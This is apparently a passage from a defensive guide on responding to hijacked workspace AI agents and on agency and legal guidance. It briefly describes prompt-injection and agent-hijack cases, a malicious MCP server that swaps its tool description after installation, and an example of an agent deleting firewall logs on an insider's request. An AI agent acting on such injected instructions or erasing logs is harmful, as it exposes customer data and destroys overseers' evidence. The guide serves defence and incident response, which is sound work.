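Testing the stop control also matters, because some settings take effect slowly. PromptArmor notes that changes to who can use Microsoft's Frontier preview program, which includes Cowork, may take three hours to apply. An administrator who removes an employee from the program to stop a hijacked Cowork agent could find it still running hours later. Cowork has a separate setting that blocks the agent itself, and the administrator should test how long that takes to work too.

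### Responding to a suspected hijack

Suppose a customer reports an odd email from the sales agent. The administrator can't yet tell whether somebody hijacked the agent or it made a mistake, but can start responding right away because the first steps are the same in either case.

1. **Suspend the agent.** OpenAI lets administrators unpublish or delete an agent, and its launch announcement also mentions suspension. Deleting a workspace agent is permanent, so suspension is the better first step. The administrator should then confirm that no scheduled run starts.

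2. **Revoke its tokens.** This has to happen separately in every connected application. The administrator should also cancel any access token that lets other software start the agent. An access token that an attacker has already copied may work until it expires.

3. **Preserve the logs.** OpenAI describes exportable logs for Enterprise and Edu customers that cover runs, connector calls, skills, schedules and memory. At least 99% of events should appear within 30 minutes, so the administrator should export the logs again later to catch the last ones. The log can contain the same event twice. Each event has an identifier, which prevents an investigator from counting one email as two.

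4. **Find out what the agent did.** The agent's log shows which connectors it called, but the text of a sent message or the contents of a changed record may exist only in the connected application. The investigator should check sent mail, file sharing, new user accounts and recent consents to outside applications, and should look for the text that started the incident.

5. **Remove anything that could restart the attack.** This includes schedules, altered instructions, suspicious skills and false memories. OpenAI keeps a separate memory for each user in ChatGPT and for each channel in Slack, so a false entry in a Slack channel could affect everyone who uses the agent there. The log of memory changes can reveal copies that the agent saved later. A builder can republish an earlier version of the agent, provided that it dates from before the attack.

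6. **Notify those affected.** Colleagues need to know if the agent sent them a link, even before the investigation ends. Customers need to know what data left the company, and the vendor may be able to find the same attack elsewhere.

A log that arrives half an hour late is good enough for investigating an attack but slow for stopping one. The AgentForger schedules started the forged agent every five minutes, so it could have run about six times before the first run appeared in the log. Until the log arrives, protection has to come from approvals and limits on recipients, which take effect before the agent acts.

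The agent should also be unable to alter the evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that installs security updates and has write access to all files. An insider asks it to install an update and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it does both. The directorate recommends that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete them.

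### Why a password reset may not be enough

Changing the representative's password after a suspicious email from her account may not cut off the agent's access, because the agent uses OAuth tokens instead of her password. Some providers revoke certain tokens when a password changes, depending on the type of access. The administrator should revoke the tokens directly and check that they no longer work.

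Resetting the representative's password also has no effect on the sales agent's access if the agent uses a different identity, such as a service account. An agent with an application-wide grant signs in with the application's own secret, which the administrator has to replace separately.

Some changes, such as the file sharing in Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome, last even after every token has stopped working. An attacker might also have created an administrator account or approved an outside application, and a false memory in the agent would remain when the company reconnected it.

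### What official bodies advise

On 1 May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US released joint guidance on agents (US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency [CISA], 2026). The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

Many products on sale go well beyond what the advice allows. The sales agent, with its access to private mail and customer records, would probably fail the test in its original setup. A company that followed the advice strictly would limit the agent to public price lists or not use it at all.

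The agencies divide their recommendations among those who develop, sell and operate agents. They recommend that each agent have its own identity and that no agent be able to change its own privileges. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The guidance covers hosted agents, but a customer can't redesign how a vendor's agent proves its identity. The customer can ask about this before buying.

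The NSA published separate guidance on MCP the same month, addressed first to US national security systems, the defence department and its contractors. It points out that authorisation is optional in MCP. The MCP rule that ties a token to one server therefore doesn't help customers of a server that uses no authorisation. MCP also doesn't require a particular way to renew or revoke tokens, and it leaves most decisions about logging to developers.

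An administrator's approval can also become outdated. According to the NSA, an MCP server that a company already trusts can often gain new abilities without anyone approving the change. In one demonstration involving WhatsApp, a malicious server showed a harmless tool description when the user installed it and switched to a malicious one after its second use. Even an administrator who read the description carefully at installation would have found nothing wrong.

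The NSA recommends keeping an inventory of MCP servers, recording every tool call with its exact values, and scanning the company's network for servers nobody approved. Such a scan can miss hosted agents, because when an employee connects ChatGPT to another company's MCP server, the connection runs between two outside services and doesn't cross the employer's network. The administrator has to look for it in the agent product's settings and in the list of applications that employees have authorised.

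The UK's NCSC published further advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had approved. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes it as interim advice, pending formal guidance, for organisations that build or operate agents. DIGIT reports that the NCSC recommends giving each agent a unique identity, separate from those of people and other systems. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that it also recommends having a way to shut agents down in an emergency. A customer using a hosted agent can follow these two recommendations only if the vendor provides the means.

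NIST, the US standards agency, has tested whether AI agents can be hijacked through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It concluded that evaluations need to adapt as developers fix known weaknesses. This work helps vendors and testers measure model behaviour but imposes no duty on either.

### What the law requires

None of this advice is binding on an ordinary company by itself, although a contract, a regulator or a court may refer to it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, however, is law, and as adopted in 2024 it requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents from 11 September 2026. A manufacturer must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning of one and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also inform affected users.

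The act applies to products with digital elements, which include software. A hosted service counts as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for its design and the product needs it for one of its functions. The servers behind an agent in a desktop application may therefore fall under the act. An agent that customers use only through a website probably doesn't, although other EU rules cover some cloud providers.

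Even where the act applies, it would not require manufacturers to report most of the flaws described earlier. A manufacturer must report a vulnerability once it learns that somebody has exploited it, and researchers found most of these flaws before any known attack. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak, so the rule on exploited vulnerabilities would not have required a report even if it had applied in 2025.

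Customers also have legal duties after a breach. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that decides how and why it uses personal data must report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours after learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. This applies whether the agent is hosted or runs on the company's own computers. If the sales agent leaked customers' contact details, the wholesaler would usually have to report it, even if the vendor's flaw had caused the leak. A vendor that processes the data on the wholesaler's behalf must tell the wholesaler about a breach without undue delay, and the wholesaler will often need the vendor's logs to identify whose details were taken.
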